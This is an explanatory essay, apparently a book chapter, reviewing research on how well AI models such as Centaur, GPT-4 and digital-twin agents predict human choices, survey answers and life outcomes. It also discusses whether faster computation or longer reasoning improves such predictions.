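Among the familiar experiments for which the researchers had a specialised model, Centaur beat that model in all but one. It also did well on six other kinds of task, including moral decisions and economic games. Its uncertainty about a response helped predict how long people took to give it.

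The comparison favoured Centaur because Binz and colleagues gave each specialised model a single set of parameters for all participants, although psychologists often fit such models to each person separately. Centaur could use a participant's earlier choices to adapt to, say, someone who avoids risks. In the test with three options, the specialised model had to use parameters from a two-option task, which probably explains much of its very poor score. That test was also less novel than it sounds, because Psych-101 has similar tasks with more than three options.

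The researchers also ran Centaur on its own, feeding back its own choices instead of a person's. In a two-option learning task, it earned about as many points as people did (54.1 against 52.8) and had a similar tendency to try the option it had less information about.

Another simulation used an experiment in which people predicted the moves of either other people or an artificial agent. Like the human participants, Centaur predicted people (64% correct) much better than the agent (35%). Live Science reports that Centaur's accuracy was "up to 64%" across a series of experiments, but in the paper that figure comes from this one game. Binz and colleagues count Centaur's poor predictions of the agent as a success because they wanted a model that behaves like a person. But a model that copies people's weaknesses in predicting others will not predict others better than people do, and Centaur's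 advantage is in predicting the participants whose behaviour it learned.

Centaur can also help researchers find simpler explanations. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. An AI system proposed that people counted the positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned this into a model, then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the model did not. In those cases, people had sided with a reliable expert against the majority. A weighted average of the two strategies then fitted the data as well as Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters.

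### Does Centaur understand the task?

Because Centaur is given a person's earlier choices, it might predict well without understanding the experiment. Suppose a participant has taken the sure option in 45 of 50 problems. A program that always predicts "sure" will probably be right about 90% of the time on the next problems. If the experimenter then announces that sure options no longer pay anything, the participant will stop choosing them, but the program will keep predicting "sure".

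*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* acknowledges Centaur's impressive predictions but raises the possibility that it relies on a shortcut. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses instructions by changing the text it was given. They used three altered conditions, including one without instructions, according to The Brighter Side's *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human*. A model that follows instructions should make very different predictions without them, because a person who doesn't know the rules can't do the task properly. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur's limited understanding of instructions is a fundamental weakness.

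A result in Binz and colleagues' original paper counts against the simplest version of the criticism, that Centaur only extends a participant's habits. When Centaur played on its own, with no human choices to continue, it still explored much as people do. The result isn't conclusive, because Psych-101 includes the same task, and Centaur could have learned what people typically do in it without understanding why.

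Other critics tested Centaur on abilities that psychologists know well. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that it could recall more digits than people can and respond with superhuman speed. These differences may not matter to someone predicting which gamble a person will take, but they matter a great deal to anyone who wants to use Centaur in place of human participants in a new experiment, since the model may do something no person could.

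Researchers also dispute what a good prediction would prove. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) praises the work of putting so many experiments into one format, but argues that treating prediction as explanation has limits. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) calls for examining the training data carefully before drawing conclusions about cognition. Binz and colleagues had themselves described a predictive model as a first step, to be followed by a theory of the mind. They also expected hostility, and cited an old warning that a unified model might provoke an "attack of the killer bees" from specialists.

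Binz and colleagues also trained a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on the same data. It predicted familiar experiments nearly as well but was less reliable on unfamiliar ones. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a wider range of models trained on these data, from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, including Smoltaur and Qwentaur. Comparing models of different sizes trained on the same choices can help to show whether success in new situations comes from the behavioural data or from the language model's earlier training.

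### Choices that depend on another person

In a strategic game, unlike in a gamble, the best choice may depend on what another player does. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied 93,460 decisions by 4,673 Americans in 2,416 games. Both players chose between two options, and their choices together determined how many points each got. Participants played 20 different games, with a new opponent each time, and saw no results until the end.

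The standard prediction from game theory is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player would gain by changing only their own strategy. Its completeness was only 22%. A model that allowed for shallow reasoning about the opponent, random errors and dislike of risk reached 82%. When the researchers let a neural network adjust the depth of reasoning and the amount of error for each game, completeness rose to 97%.

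These scores use a different upper limit from the one in the original definition. Nobody knows the best achievable error for these games, so Zhu and colleagues used the error of an unrestricted neural network. A score of 97% means the model improved on random guessing by 97% as much as the network did. If the network missed something important about how people play, the true completeness would be lower.

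The most useful adjustment was letting the amount of random error vary between games. Zhu and colleagues used the same formula as in the running example, where η determines how consistently people choose the better option. Suppose one option is worth 5 points more than the other. If η is 0.4 in an easy game, 88% of players will choose the better option, and if η is 0.1 in a hard game, 62% will. A predictor who knows all of this and always names the better option will still be wrong about 38% of the players in the hard game. Computing faster would not help, because the formula treats the remaining variation as random.

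Some games are easy because one option is better whatever the other player does. But if option A gives you 17 or 30 points and option B gives you 34 or 15, depending on the other player's choice, you have to work out what that person is likely to do. The researchers combined features like this into an index of complexity. A game scored higher if, for example, it required more steps of reasoning or involved awkward trade-offs between payoffs. The index also took into account the size and spread of the payoffs and inequality between the players.

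To check the index, the researchers ran a second experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 people. In more complex games, people took longer to decide and felt less certain that they had chosen well. The correlations were only 0.23 and 0.24, so the index explains about 5–6% of the variation in each. As before, people responded less strongly to differences in payoff when the game was complex.

### The reasons people give

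All these models infer what matters to people from their choices. Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026), in *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, asked people directly for their reasons. In a Berlin laboratory, 86 adults chose between gambles in 20 problems, most from the original work on prospect theory. After each choice, they wrote how and why they had made it, usually in about 27 words.

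The researchers had a list of 47 possible reasons for choosing a gamble, such as wanting a guaranteed amount or a higher maximum prize. Each reason had a formal rule that determines which gamble it favours. A language model read each explanation and rated, from 0 to 100, its confidence that the person had used each reason. The researchers counted reasons rated at least 80 as present, and predicted the gamble that most of those reasons favoured. The prediction matched the person's choice in 95% of cases.

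Participants wrote their explanations after choosing, so the 95% is not a forecast. Someone who has just taken the £40 may write that she wanted to be certain of getting something, which makes it easy to tell which option she took. The researchers told the language model to ignore direct statements of the choice, but the reasons can still reveal it. Fuławka and colleagues also acknowledge that how people explain a choice afterwards can differ from the thinking that led to it.

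In a test of real forecasting, the models predicted a held-out fifth of each person's choices without using the explanations that went with them. They used only how often each reason had appeared in the rest of the data.

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy on hidden choices |
|---|---|
| Reasons that were common overall | 65.1% |
| The same person's reasons in other problems | 65.1% |
| Other people's reasons in the same problem | 76.3% |
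| Reasons in the same problem among similar people | 76.8% |
| Prospect theory, fitted to these data | 73.1% |
| Prospect theory, with its published 1992 parameters | 74.8% |

The best model beat prospect theory by 2 to 4 percentage points, but it used other participants' explanations of their choices in the same 20 problems, which wouldn't be available for a new gamble. The written explanations may not be why it did better. When the researchers ignored them and used only the reasons consistent with people's choices, predictions based on the problem were just as accurate. The explanations did improve accuracy in some of the other comparisons, by up to 3.5 points, and they pointed to fewer reasons.

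More surprisingly, knowing a person's own reasons did not improve the predictions. The same person may want certainty in one problem and care about the biggest prize in another, depending on the odds. In this experiment, knowing which gamble people faced was far more useful than knowing who was choosing. This kind of prediction could help a lottery company estimate how thousands of customers will respond to a new game, but it is less helpful for predicting what one of them will do.

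### What these experiments leave out

Participants in choice experiments know their options, and usually what each could pay. Someone thinking of leaving her job has to come up with the options herself and guess how each might turn out. Zhu and colleagues make a similar point about strategy, noting that in real life an opponent's intentions and the possible outcomes may be unclear. Before a program could use any of the formulas above, it would have to work out how the person sees her situation, which is the difficulty the café example illustrated.

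The stakes are also small. Zhu and colleagues guaranteed their participants $2 and offered a bonus of at most 50 cents, and Fuławka and colleagues paid €17, plus or minus up to €3. People might think harder about a choice if they could lose their house, which would make them more consistent and easier to predict. They might also panic, or ask a friend for advice. Experiments with small prizes can't show which effect is larger.

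Most of these tasks suit a program that learns from past choices, because thousands of people face the same problem or one person makes dozens of similar choices under the same rules. By contrast, few people choose between the same two job offers, and they don't make that choice repeatedly. Psych-101 also lacks most of the personal information, such as age, personality and income, that might help predict an unusual decision, and its participants come mainly from rich Western countries.

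Participants also had little reason to be unpredictable. A gamble pays the same whether or not a researcher predicted the choice. In the games studied by Zhu and colleagues, players never learned what their opponents had done, so they couldn't exploit an opponent's habits or notice an opponent exploiting theirs. They would have a reason to change how they play if they repeatedly faced a program that learns from every move.

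## Simulating real people and forecasting their lives

In the gambling experiment by Fuławka and colleagues, knowing which problem people faced helped much more than knowing who was choosing. A health department choosing between two vaccination leaflets needs to know only which one will persuade more people, not who those people are. But a doctor talking to a hesitant patient needs to know how that patient will react, and a life insurer wants to know what will happen to its customers years from now. Researchers have used AI to predict the average response of a group, one person's answers, and the course of a person's later life. Group averages are by far the easiest to predict.

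### The average of a group

A survey experiment shows a message to some randomly chosen participants and compares their average answer with that of people who didn't see it. The difference is the treatment effect. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, collected 70 such experiments from the United States, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They gave GPT-4 the materials and profiles of invented participants, with details such as age, education, ethnicity and political party. GPT-4 estimated how these people would respond under each condition, and the researchers compared the averages. If the simulated people rate a carbon tax at 50 out of 100 without the message and 56 with it, the predicted effect is 6 points.

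The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, covered a slightly different set of 476 effects and reported a correlation of 0.85. GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Memorization can't explain this accuracy, because the correlations stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted online by the time GPT-4's training data ended.

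However, the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, an error that doesn't lower the correlation. A charity could still use such predictions to choose between messages, but not to decide whether the best one is worth the cost of printing. According to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, human forecasters also overestimated the effects. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. Bickley also mentions that the predictions were more accurate for white and Republican samples.

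GPT-4 did worse on a second collection of 15 "megastudies", which contained 606 effects. A megastudy tests many interventions at once, such as a dozen ways to encourage people to exercise. taz, which describes these as field experiments, says GPT-4 was much less accurate on them. Its correlations were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

Other studies of group averages also found that GPT-4 did about as well as experts. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts from two language models and 119 experts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the real effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the experts' pooled forecasts and only 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

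TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* describes a test by Rotem Monsa, Aviv Zohar and Shahar Arzy. They had GPT-4 write personality questions based on a psychiatric manual and an astrology textbook, then estimate the average answer to each. When 600 people answered the questions, the correlation between the estimated and real averages was 0.71 for the psychiatric questions and 0.85 for the astrological ones. GPT-4 could evidently predict which statements people tend to agree with, even when the theory behind them was nonsense. The researchers warn that predicting average answers doesn't show that a questionnaire can measure differences between individuals.

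Predictions get worse when people react in different ways. Panfilova and colleagues describe a study that used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A main effect is an overall difference, such as a message raising average support for a tax. In an interaction, the effect depends on something else. For example, the message might persuade Democrats but annoy Republicans. Predicting an interaction requires knowing how people differ, which matters even more when predicting a single person.

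### Why averages are easier to predict

Suppose people's ratings of a tax average 50 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 30. The average rating in a random sample of n people has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For 1,000 people, this is about 0.95, so 95% of such samples will have an average between 48 and 52. A model given only the typical rating of 50 can therefore predict the survey's average almost perfectly, but if it predicts 50 for one person, it will often be wrong by 30 points or more.

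The same is true of effects. Suppose a message raises the average rating of the tax from 50 to 54. With 1,000 people in each group, a researcher would probably detect the difference. But if the ratings in each group follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the message would rate the tax higher than a random person from the other group only about 54% of the time. A model could predict the average effect exactly and still be almost no help in predicting how any particular reader will rate the tax.

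Averaging cancels errors only when they point in different directions, so it doesn't correct GPT-4's tendency to overestimate effects, where most errors point the same way. When errors do cancel, the average can make a model look more accurate than it is. If a model overestimates support for a tax by 10 points among younger people and underestimates it by 10 points among an equal number of older people, its overall figure will be exactly right. Morris and Leff (2026) describe a similar pattern in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*. Their survey firm, Verasight, had earlier found that simulated samples could come within four percentage points of the public's answers to common political questions, but that this overall accuracy concealed many errors about subgroups.

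Predicting a group well can also look like insight into individuals. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Jagelka, Luttmer and Schwartzstein, 2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to read pairs of life stories and choose which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories differed in things like income, longevity and working conditions. GPT-5.4's choice was a better predictor of a person's choice than another person's was.

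GPT-5.4 may not have needed to know anything about individuals to get this result. If 70% of people prefer the first life, two randomly chosen people will make the same choice 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but a model that always picks the more popular life will match a random person 70% of the time. The other people in the study were also choosing for themselves rather than trying to predict anyone else's choice. A friend who was trying to guess your choice might do much better.

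### Agents built from interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park and colleagues (2024) used two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans to predict how each person would answer a set of questions. Many of the questions came from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and opinion. The researchers gave a language model each person's interview and had it answer as that person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves, then again two weeks later so the researchers could see how consistent they were.

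According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the agents scored 85% on the survey. The researchers calculated this normalised score by dividing the agents' accuracy by the participants' accuracy in reproducing their own answers. If a woman repeats 80% of her answers and her agent gets 68% of all her answers right, the agent scores 85%, even though it gets about one answer in three wrong.

Agents that knew only people's demographic details scored about 70%. The interview added about 15 points, half the gap between 70% and a perfect score. This is probably the best evidence so far that a machine can learn about a particular person from a conversation, but most of the 85% came from knowing what kind of person was answering. The second sitting is also an imperfect measure of the highest achievable score, so the agents may look closer to perfect than they are.

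Results for single questions varied widely. The table gives some of those that Park and colleagues report for agents based on GPT-4o.

| Question | Answers the agents got right | Normalised accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you live in the same place as at age 16? | 75% | 85% | 0.72 |
| Are men better suited to politics? | 78% | 88% | 0.28 |
| Does the country spend too much or too little on health? | 70% | 91% | 0.36 |
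| Will the United States fight another war within ten years? | 51% | 62% | 0.15 |
| Does the country spend too much or too little on space exploration? | 33% | 45% | 0.17 |

The agents did well on where people grew up, which someone is likely to mention in a two-hour interview about their life. They scored only 33% on the space exploration question, the same as random guessing among its three answers (too much, too little and about right).

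The agents did poorly on space exploration because they had no good way to infer people's opinions, not because people answered at random. Dividing the first column by the second shows that people repeated about 73% of their answers on space, nearly as many as the 77% they repeated on health, so their opinions about space were fairly stable.

On the question about men and politics, the agents were right 78% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.28. They could have scored well by predicting the more popular answer for nearly everyone.

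### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model that is given a real person's data and asked to answer as that person would. Toubia (2025) tested such twins in 19 preregistered studies (the researchers recorded their plans in advance). Each twin drew on detailed data about one member of a national panel of Americans. The studies covered many subjects, including material new to the twins.

The twins reproduced people's answers with 75% accuracy, but generic personas based only on demographics were just as accurate. The correlation between the twins' answers and people's real answers was about 0.2. A judge with a correlation of 0.2 puts 56% of pairs of people in the right order, by the formula used earlier for personality scores. Much of the twins' accuracy may therefore come from giving typical answers, which an advertiser can't use to predict which customers will like an advert more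 than others do.

A correlation of 0.2 also has to be judged against how inconsistent people are themselves. In the data from Park and colleagues, people's two answers about health spending had a correlation of only about 0.49. Compared with that limit, 0.2 is not as weak as it sounds, though it still leaves plenty of room for improvement.

Detailed data helped the interview-based agents much more than it helped the accuracy of these twins, perhaps partly because the interviews matched the questions more closely. A long interview about someone's life covers many of the subjects in the General Social Survey, but it may reveal little about how they would react to an unfamiliar product. Similarly, the couples studied by Eyal and colleagues improved only on the questions they had been able to ask about.

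### Reactions to social media posts

The largest test on individuals used social media posts. In *LLM Agents Predict Social Media Reactions but Do Not Outperform Text Classifiers*, Bojic, Felfernig and colleagues (2026) asked 1,511 Serbian adults how they would react to 56 posts about subjects ranging from entertainment to politics. They could like a post, dislike it, comment, share it or do nothing. The researchers then gave 27 language models a description of each person and asked them to predict that person's reactions. The descriptions contained either demographic details only, those details with some attitudes and preferences, or nearly everything the person had told the researchers.

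The models' average accuracy was 70.7%, and the best model, xAI's Grok 3 Mini Fast, scored 76.3%. According to the Brazilian magazine Revista Bula, always predicting the most common response would have been more accurate, at about 79.3%. That figure is high because some reactions, such as sharing, were rare.

The second study was a better test because the models had to predict only whether someone would like or dislike a post, and the researchers used measures that don't reward guessing the more common answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash were right about 67% of the time, again slightly below the baseline, since always predicting "like" would have been right for nearly 70% of the posts. But their balanced accuracy was about 65.5%, compared with 50% for that baseline, so they had some ability to predict who would dislike which posts.

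The researchers also reported the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between predicted and actual answers when there are only two possible answers. It is 0 for a program whose predictions carry no information and 1 for a perfect one. The best models reached 0.29. The table shows invented results for 100 posts that roughly match all of these figures.

| | Predicted "like" | Predicted "dislike" |
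|---|---|---|
| 70 posts that people liked | 48 | 22 |
| 30 posts that people disliked | 11 | 19 |

This model is right about 67 posts, three fewer than a program that always predicts "like". But 19 of the 41 posts it marks as disliked (46%) are disliked, compared with 30% of posts chosen at random. *Can you out-predict the AI?*, the lead researcher's page about the study, similarly reports that the models could flag people who might object to a post 54% better than chance. A company could make some use of this to avoid annoying customers, though more than half of the customers it left out would have liked the post.

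Knowing more about each person barely helped. In the first study, the fullest descriptions raised average accuracy from 69.6% to 71.5%, and in the second the benefit almost disappeared. The choice of model mattered much more, with 13 percentage points between the best and the worst. The exception was including a person's political position, which in some conditions raised the models' success at identifying who would reject a political post from 57% to 66%. This makes sense because, while trust in the courts is unrelated to whether someone likes cat videos, a person's politics directly affects how they react to a politician's post.

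A much simpler program, a text classifier, did better than all of the language models, with a Matthews correlation of 0.36. It counted the words in the description and the post, gave more weight to distinctive words, and learned from other examples which combinations went with likes and dislikes. The comparison is a little unfair, because the classifier had trained on reactions from this study and the language models had not. Someone with no data on past reactions would have to use a language model. But the result gives no reason to think the language models were doing anything as sophisticated as imagining themselves in the person's position.

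The models were also too optimistic. In the second study, they correctly predicted 67.9% of reactions to positive posts and 54.8% of reactions to negative ones. A politician who used them to test a speech might therefore get too little warning of a backlash.

All of these reactions were what people said they would do. On a real social network, a friend's comment or a thousand existing likes might change their mind, and they might argue about a post they said they would ignore. The test therefore shows how well models predict survey answers about behaviour, which may be easier than predicting the behaviour itself.

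### What happens years later

The best-known attempt to forecast people's lives was the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and many colleagues reported in 2020. It used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed more than 4,000 families repeatedly, from the child's birth to age nine, and collected nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each.

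The organisers invited other researchers to predict six things about these families when the child was fifteen: the child's grades, the child's "grit" (perseverance), whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it suffered, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether that carer had taken part in job training. The 160 teams that submitted predictions could see the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers tested them on families whose outcomes they hadn't seen.

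The organisers scored the predictions by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (\text{outcome} - \text{prediction})^2}{\sum (\text{outcome} - \text{average outcome})^2}$$

Predicting the average outcome for every family would score about 0, and perfect predictions would score 1. The best scores were about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. A simple model did almost as well using only four pieces of information, including the mother's education and how the family was doing on a similar measure when the child was nine.

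Accuracy drops sharply between predicting groups and predicting individuals, but these results show no further drop for later lives. A score of 0.2 is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.45, higher than the digital twins achieved for people's answers in the present. A score of 0.05 is equivalent to about 0.22, roughly the same as the twins. How well later lives can be predicted depends heavily on how stable the outcome is. A child who does well at school at nine will often do well at fifteen, but a family that was secure when the child was nine can still be evicted.

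Predictions that score low can also contain useful information about risk. Suppose 800 families each have a 3% chance of eviction and 200 families each have a 15% chance. A program that knows every family's risk exactly would score only about 0.05, even though some families are five times as likely as others to be evicted. A charity could use the program to decide where to offer help with rent. But if the charity told all 200 high-risk families that they were going to be evicted, it would be wrong for about 170 of them.

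To find out why the predictions had been so poor, Lundberg, Salganik and other colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, and published the results in 2024. They separated prediction error into two parts:

$$\text{expected error} = \text{irreducible error} + \text{learning error}$$

Learning error is what a program gets wrong because it hasn't found the best rule for using its data, and more examples or a better method can reduce it. Irreducible error remains even with the best possible rule, because families with identical records can have different futures. Only different information can reduce irreducible error.

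One source of irreducible error is that some events that decide an outcome happen after researchers collect the data. Suppose two mothers give the same answers in every interview until their children are nine. A year later, one mother's employer closes, and she is evicted because she can't pay the rent. No program could have predicted from those answers which mother would be evicted.

Other causes exist at the time but don't appear in the data. For example, an aunt might help a boy with his homework every evening without any survey recording it. Surveys can also measure the right thing badly, for instance by putting a family slightly short of money in the same category as one that has just run out.

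The errors in the original challenge suggest that missing information was the main problem, because teams using very different methods tended to make large errors about the same families. If some methods had been much better than others at finding hidden patterns, the errors would have varied more by method. Still, 4,000 families is a small number from which to learn about 13,000 variables, so a much larger study might reduce the learning error.

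In Denmark, Germans Savcisens, Sune Lehmann and colleagues had data on far more people. They used national records to build life2vec, which they described in 2023. It treats a life as a sequence of events, such as a new job, a change of income, a move or a diagnosis, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. The program first learned how such events tend to follow one another, and then learned to predict particular outcomes.

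Its best-known prediction was whether people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. The reported accuracy was about 78% in a test group where about half the people had died. Deaths at these ages are much rarer in the general population, so false alarms would be as big a problem as they were for the lie detector at the airport. If 15 people in 1,000 died, a program that correctly classified 78% of those who died and 78% of those who survived would flag about 12 of the people who died and about 217 survivors.

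An early death is also easier to forecast than many other life events, because some of its causes develop slowly and leave records. A man with heart disease may have years of hospital visits before he dies of it. If he instead moves to another country because he met someone at a party, no comparable records precede the move.

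## Whether faster processing gives better predictions

The claim that machines will read people better because they process information faster depends on four others:

1. Reading minds is a kind of computation.
2. Machines compute faster than people.
3. More computation gives better predictions.
4. The predictions arrive in time to use.

Two writers make part of this argument. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. Such a system would read people at least as well as people do, but only because it has every human ability by definition. Kenneth Payne argues in *Will machines make strategy?*, published in Engelsberg Ideas, that machines have great potential because "biology constrains human cognition in ways that do not apply to machines".

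Payne asked a language model whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The model's training data ended in the summer of 2021, about half a year before the invasion. In nine out of ten attempts it rated an invasion "likely", meaning a probability of 60–79%, partly because of Vladimir Putin's defensiveness and sensitivity to slights. But a model that overestimated the risk of every war would also have predicted this one. Payne also thinks human minds are much harder for machines than board games, where memory and fast search matter most.

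### Computation and speed

Inverse planning shows that at least some mind-reading can be done by computation, since it can use Bayes' rule to estimate the probabilities of what someone wants from their walk past a café. A machine could make equally good predictions without the mixture of instinctive empathy and conscious reflection that Payne describes in human mind-reading. A more serious objection to relying on speed is that people also learn what others think by asking them, as the couples studied by Eyal and colleagues did, and a faster computer can't make someone answer sooner.

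Machines compute faster than people, though it is hard to say by how much. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes a survey by Zheng and Meister, which found that people handled roughly 10 bits of relevant information a second in typing, movement, perception and memory tasks. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For instance, someone who types 120 words a minute produces about ten characters a second. If each character carries about one bit, because the earlier letters make it fairly predictable, that comes to 10 bits a second.

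The figure of 10 bits a second includes only information that changes the outcome of the task. How hard a typist presses a key doesn't count, because the text stays the same. Recognising that a friend sounds hurt may take a lot of processing in the brain, but the result, "hurt" or "not hurt", is at most one bit. Comparing this figure with the number of calculations a computer chip performs would therefore greatly exaggerate the machine's lead.

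People convey information slowly, which also limits what a computer can infer about them. At 10 bits a second, a person conveys about 600 bits in a minute of conversation. A computer that is a thousand times faster can analyse those 600 bits more thoroughly, but it still has to wait for the person's next sentence to get more information, unless better sensors provide other data.

### What speed can buy

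Speed helps most clearly when there is a lot to read. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 133 hours, or more than three working weeks, to read two million words of somebody's messages. A program can split the messages into batches and process them all at once. In practice, this speed provides new information, because nobody would otherwise have read the messages. The language models that inferred private facts from Reddit comments had this advantage over human labellers. Once a program has read everything, reading it faster adds no information.

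A fast machine can also compare more explanations. The café example had four, but ten preferences, ten beliefs and ten moods would give 1,000. A person would probably consider only a few of these and might miss the right one, whereas a program could calculate the probability of each.

### The limit set by information

Suppose a bank has identical records for 100 mortgage customers, of whom 70 will renew and 30 will leave. A program predicts "renew" for a share q of them. Since it can't tell them apart, its expected accuracy is

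$$0.7q + 0.3(1 - q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

The best the predictor can do is predict "renew" for everyone, which is right 70% of the time, and a computer a million times faster would get the same score.

Now suppose an employee phones all 100 customers and asks whether they have compared offers from other banks.

| Answer | Renew | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| Has not compared offers | 57 | 3 |
| Has compared offers | 13 | 27 |

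The bank can now predict that the first group will renew and the second will leave, which is right in 57 + 27 = 84 cases. Asking one question has raised accuracy by 14 percentage points. A different question might not raise it at all. If the answers had split the customers into two groups of 50, with 40 renewals in one and 30 in the other, the best prediction would still be "renew" for everyone. The bank could better estimate each group's risk of leaving, but it would still be wrong about 30 customers.

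Information theory has a general version of this limit, called the data-processing inequality:

$$I(M;Y) \le I(M;X)$$

M is what someone wants or believes, X is all the evidence the machine has, including what it learned in training, and Y is anything it computes from that evidence. I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality means that no calculation can extract more information about M than X contains.

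In chess, unlike in predicting people, the position and the rules contain everything needed to find the best move, so a faster computer can keep getting closer to it.

Faster processing could still improve predictions within this limit, because people may use the available evidence badly. If the bank's employees predicted renewals with only 60% accuracy from the original records, a program could beat them by 10 points without any new information. The room for improvement depends on the task. It was small in the experiments on gambles, where an unrestricted network only slightly outperformed prospect theory, and probably small in the Fragile Families Challenge, where very different methods made large errors about the same families.

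### Reasoning about other people's reasoning

Higher-order theory of mind looks like a better case for speed, because the amount of work can grow very quickly. Suppose a player considers ten things that her opponent might believe. If each of these includes ten possible beliefs about her own beliefs, there are 100 combinations, and another order makes 1,000. When each order multiplies the work by b, a machine that is s times faster can handle

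$$\frac{\log s}{\log b}$$

more orders in the same time. With b = 10, a thousandfold advantage in speed buys three more orders, and a millionfold advantage buys six. With b = 2, a thousandfold advantage buys about ten.

Reasoning further about what other people will think can help, but how much depends on the opponent. In one game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects random choices expects an average of 50 and picks 33. Someone who expects others to reason that way picks 22, and someone who goes one step further picks 15. Repeating the step forever leads to 0, the equilibrium.

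In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiments, the average first guess in this game was about 37, so the target was about 25. A guess of 22 would have been much closer than a guess of 0. Economists call this kind of model "level-k", where k is the number of steps a player takes. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong (2004) developed a related "cognitive hierarchy" model, in which each player assumes that the others take fewer steps, but not all the same number. They found that an average of about 1.5 steps fitted many games.

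If an opponent takes two steps of reasoning, the best reply takes three. A machine that can take ten gains nothing from the other seven, and will play badly if it assumes that its opponent can take them too. It would benefit more from knowing how many steps the opponent takes, which it has to learn by watching her. People can reason more deeply than they usually do in these games, since most people in the study by Street and colleagues could follow statements with five nested mental states. But the statements told them what to consider, so they didn't have to work that out themselves.

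Simulations also suggest that the benefits of deeper reasoning shrink quickly. Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij (2013) had artificial players compete in four games, including versions of rock-paper-scissors. First-order and second-order players clearly beat opponents who reasoned at a lower order, but third-order reasoning added much less. These were simple games between programs, and a human opponent may change how she plays to avoid being predicted.

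### Longer reasoning

Language models that write out their reasoning before answering provide a more direct test of whether extra computation improves predictions. The results conflict, partly because "longer reasoning" can refer to several different things.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including some reasoning models, on three theory-of-mind tests. The reasoning models did better than comparable ordinary models on one test, worse on another, and had mixed results on HiToM, a test with up to four orders of belief. On HiToM, OpenAI's o3 got 83.8% right at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest. Effort made very little difference on the other two tests.

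Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation hurts performance on complex theory-of-mind tasks. However, they limited answers to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters in English, for all models where they could adjust the limit. Wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, were concentrated between about 8,000 and 10,000 characters, so the limit may have cut many of them off. Such cutoffs could also explain part of o3's decline if the limit applied to it.

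Another of their results fits this explanation. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, scored 48.1% on HiToM when it reasoned freely and 55.8% with reasoning turned off. When the researchers stopped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, it scored 70.6%. Some reasoning evidently helped a lot, as long as the model finished in time. Harder questions also tend to produce longer answers, so a link between length and error doesn't show that length caused the error.

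*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence that extra effort can lead a model to wrong answers. One of its tests uses reworded versions of the Sally and Anne story. Half of the questions are controls in which the character's belief is true. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at three levels of effort.

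| Model and effort | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| o3-mini, high | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| o1, low | 98.5 | 37.0 | 67.8 |
| o1, medium | 96.0 | 45.5 | 70.8 |
| o1, high | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini got nearly all the false-belief questions right, but its overall score stayed the same because it increasingly treated characters as mistaken when they weren't. A model that always assumed characters were mistaken would get every false-belief question right and every true-belief question wrong. The larger o1 made this mistake less often as it reasoned more. In another test, about someone searching a home for an object, o3-mini improved from 55.0% to 71.5% with more effort, while o1 stayed at about 76%.

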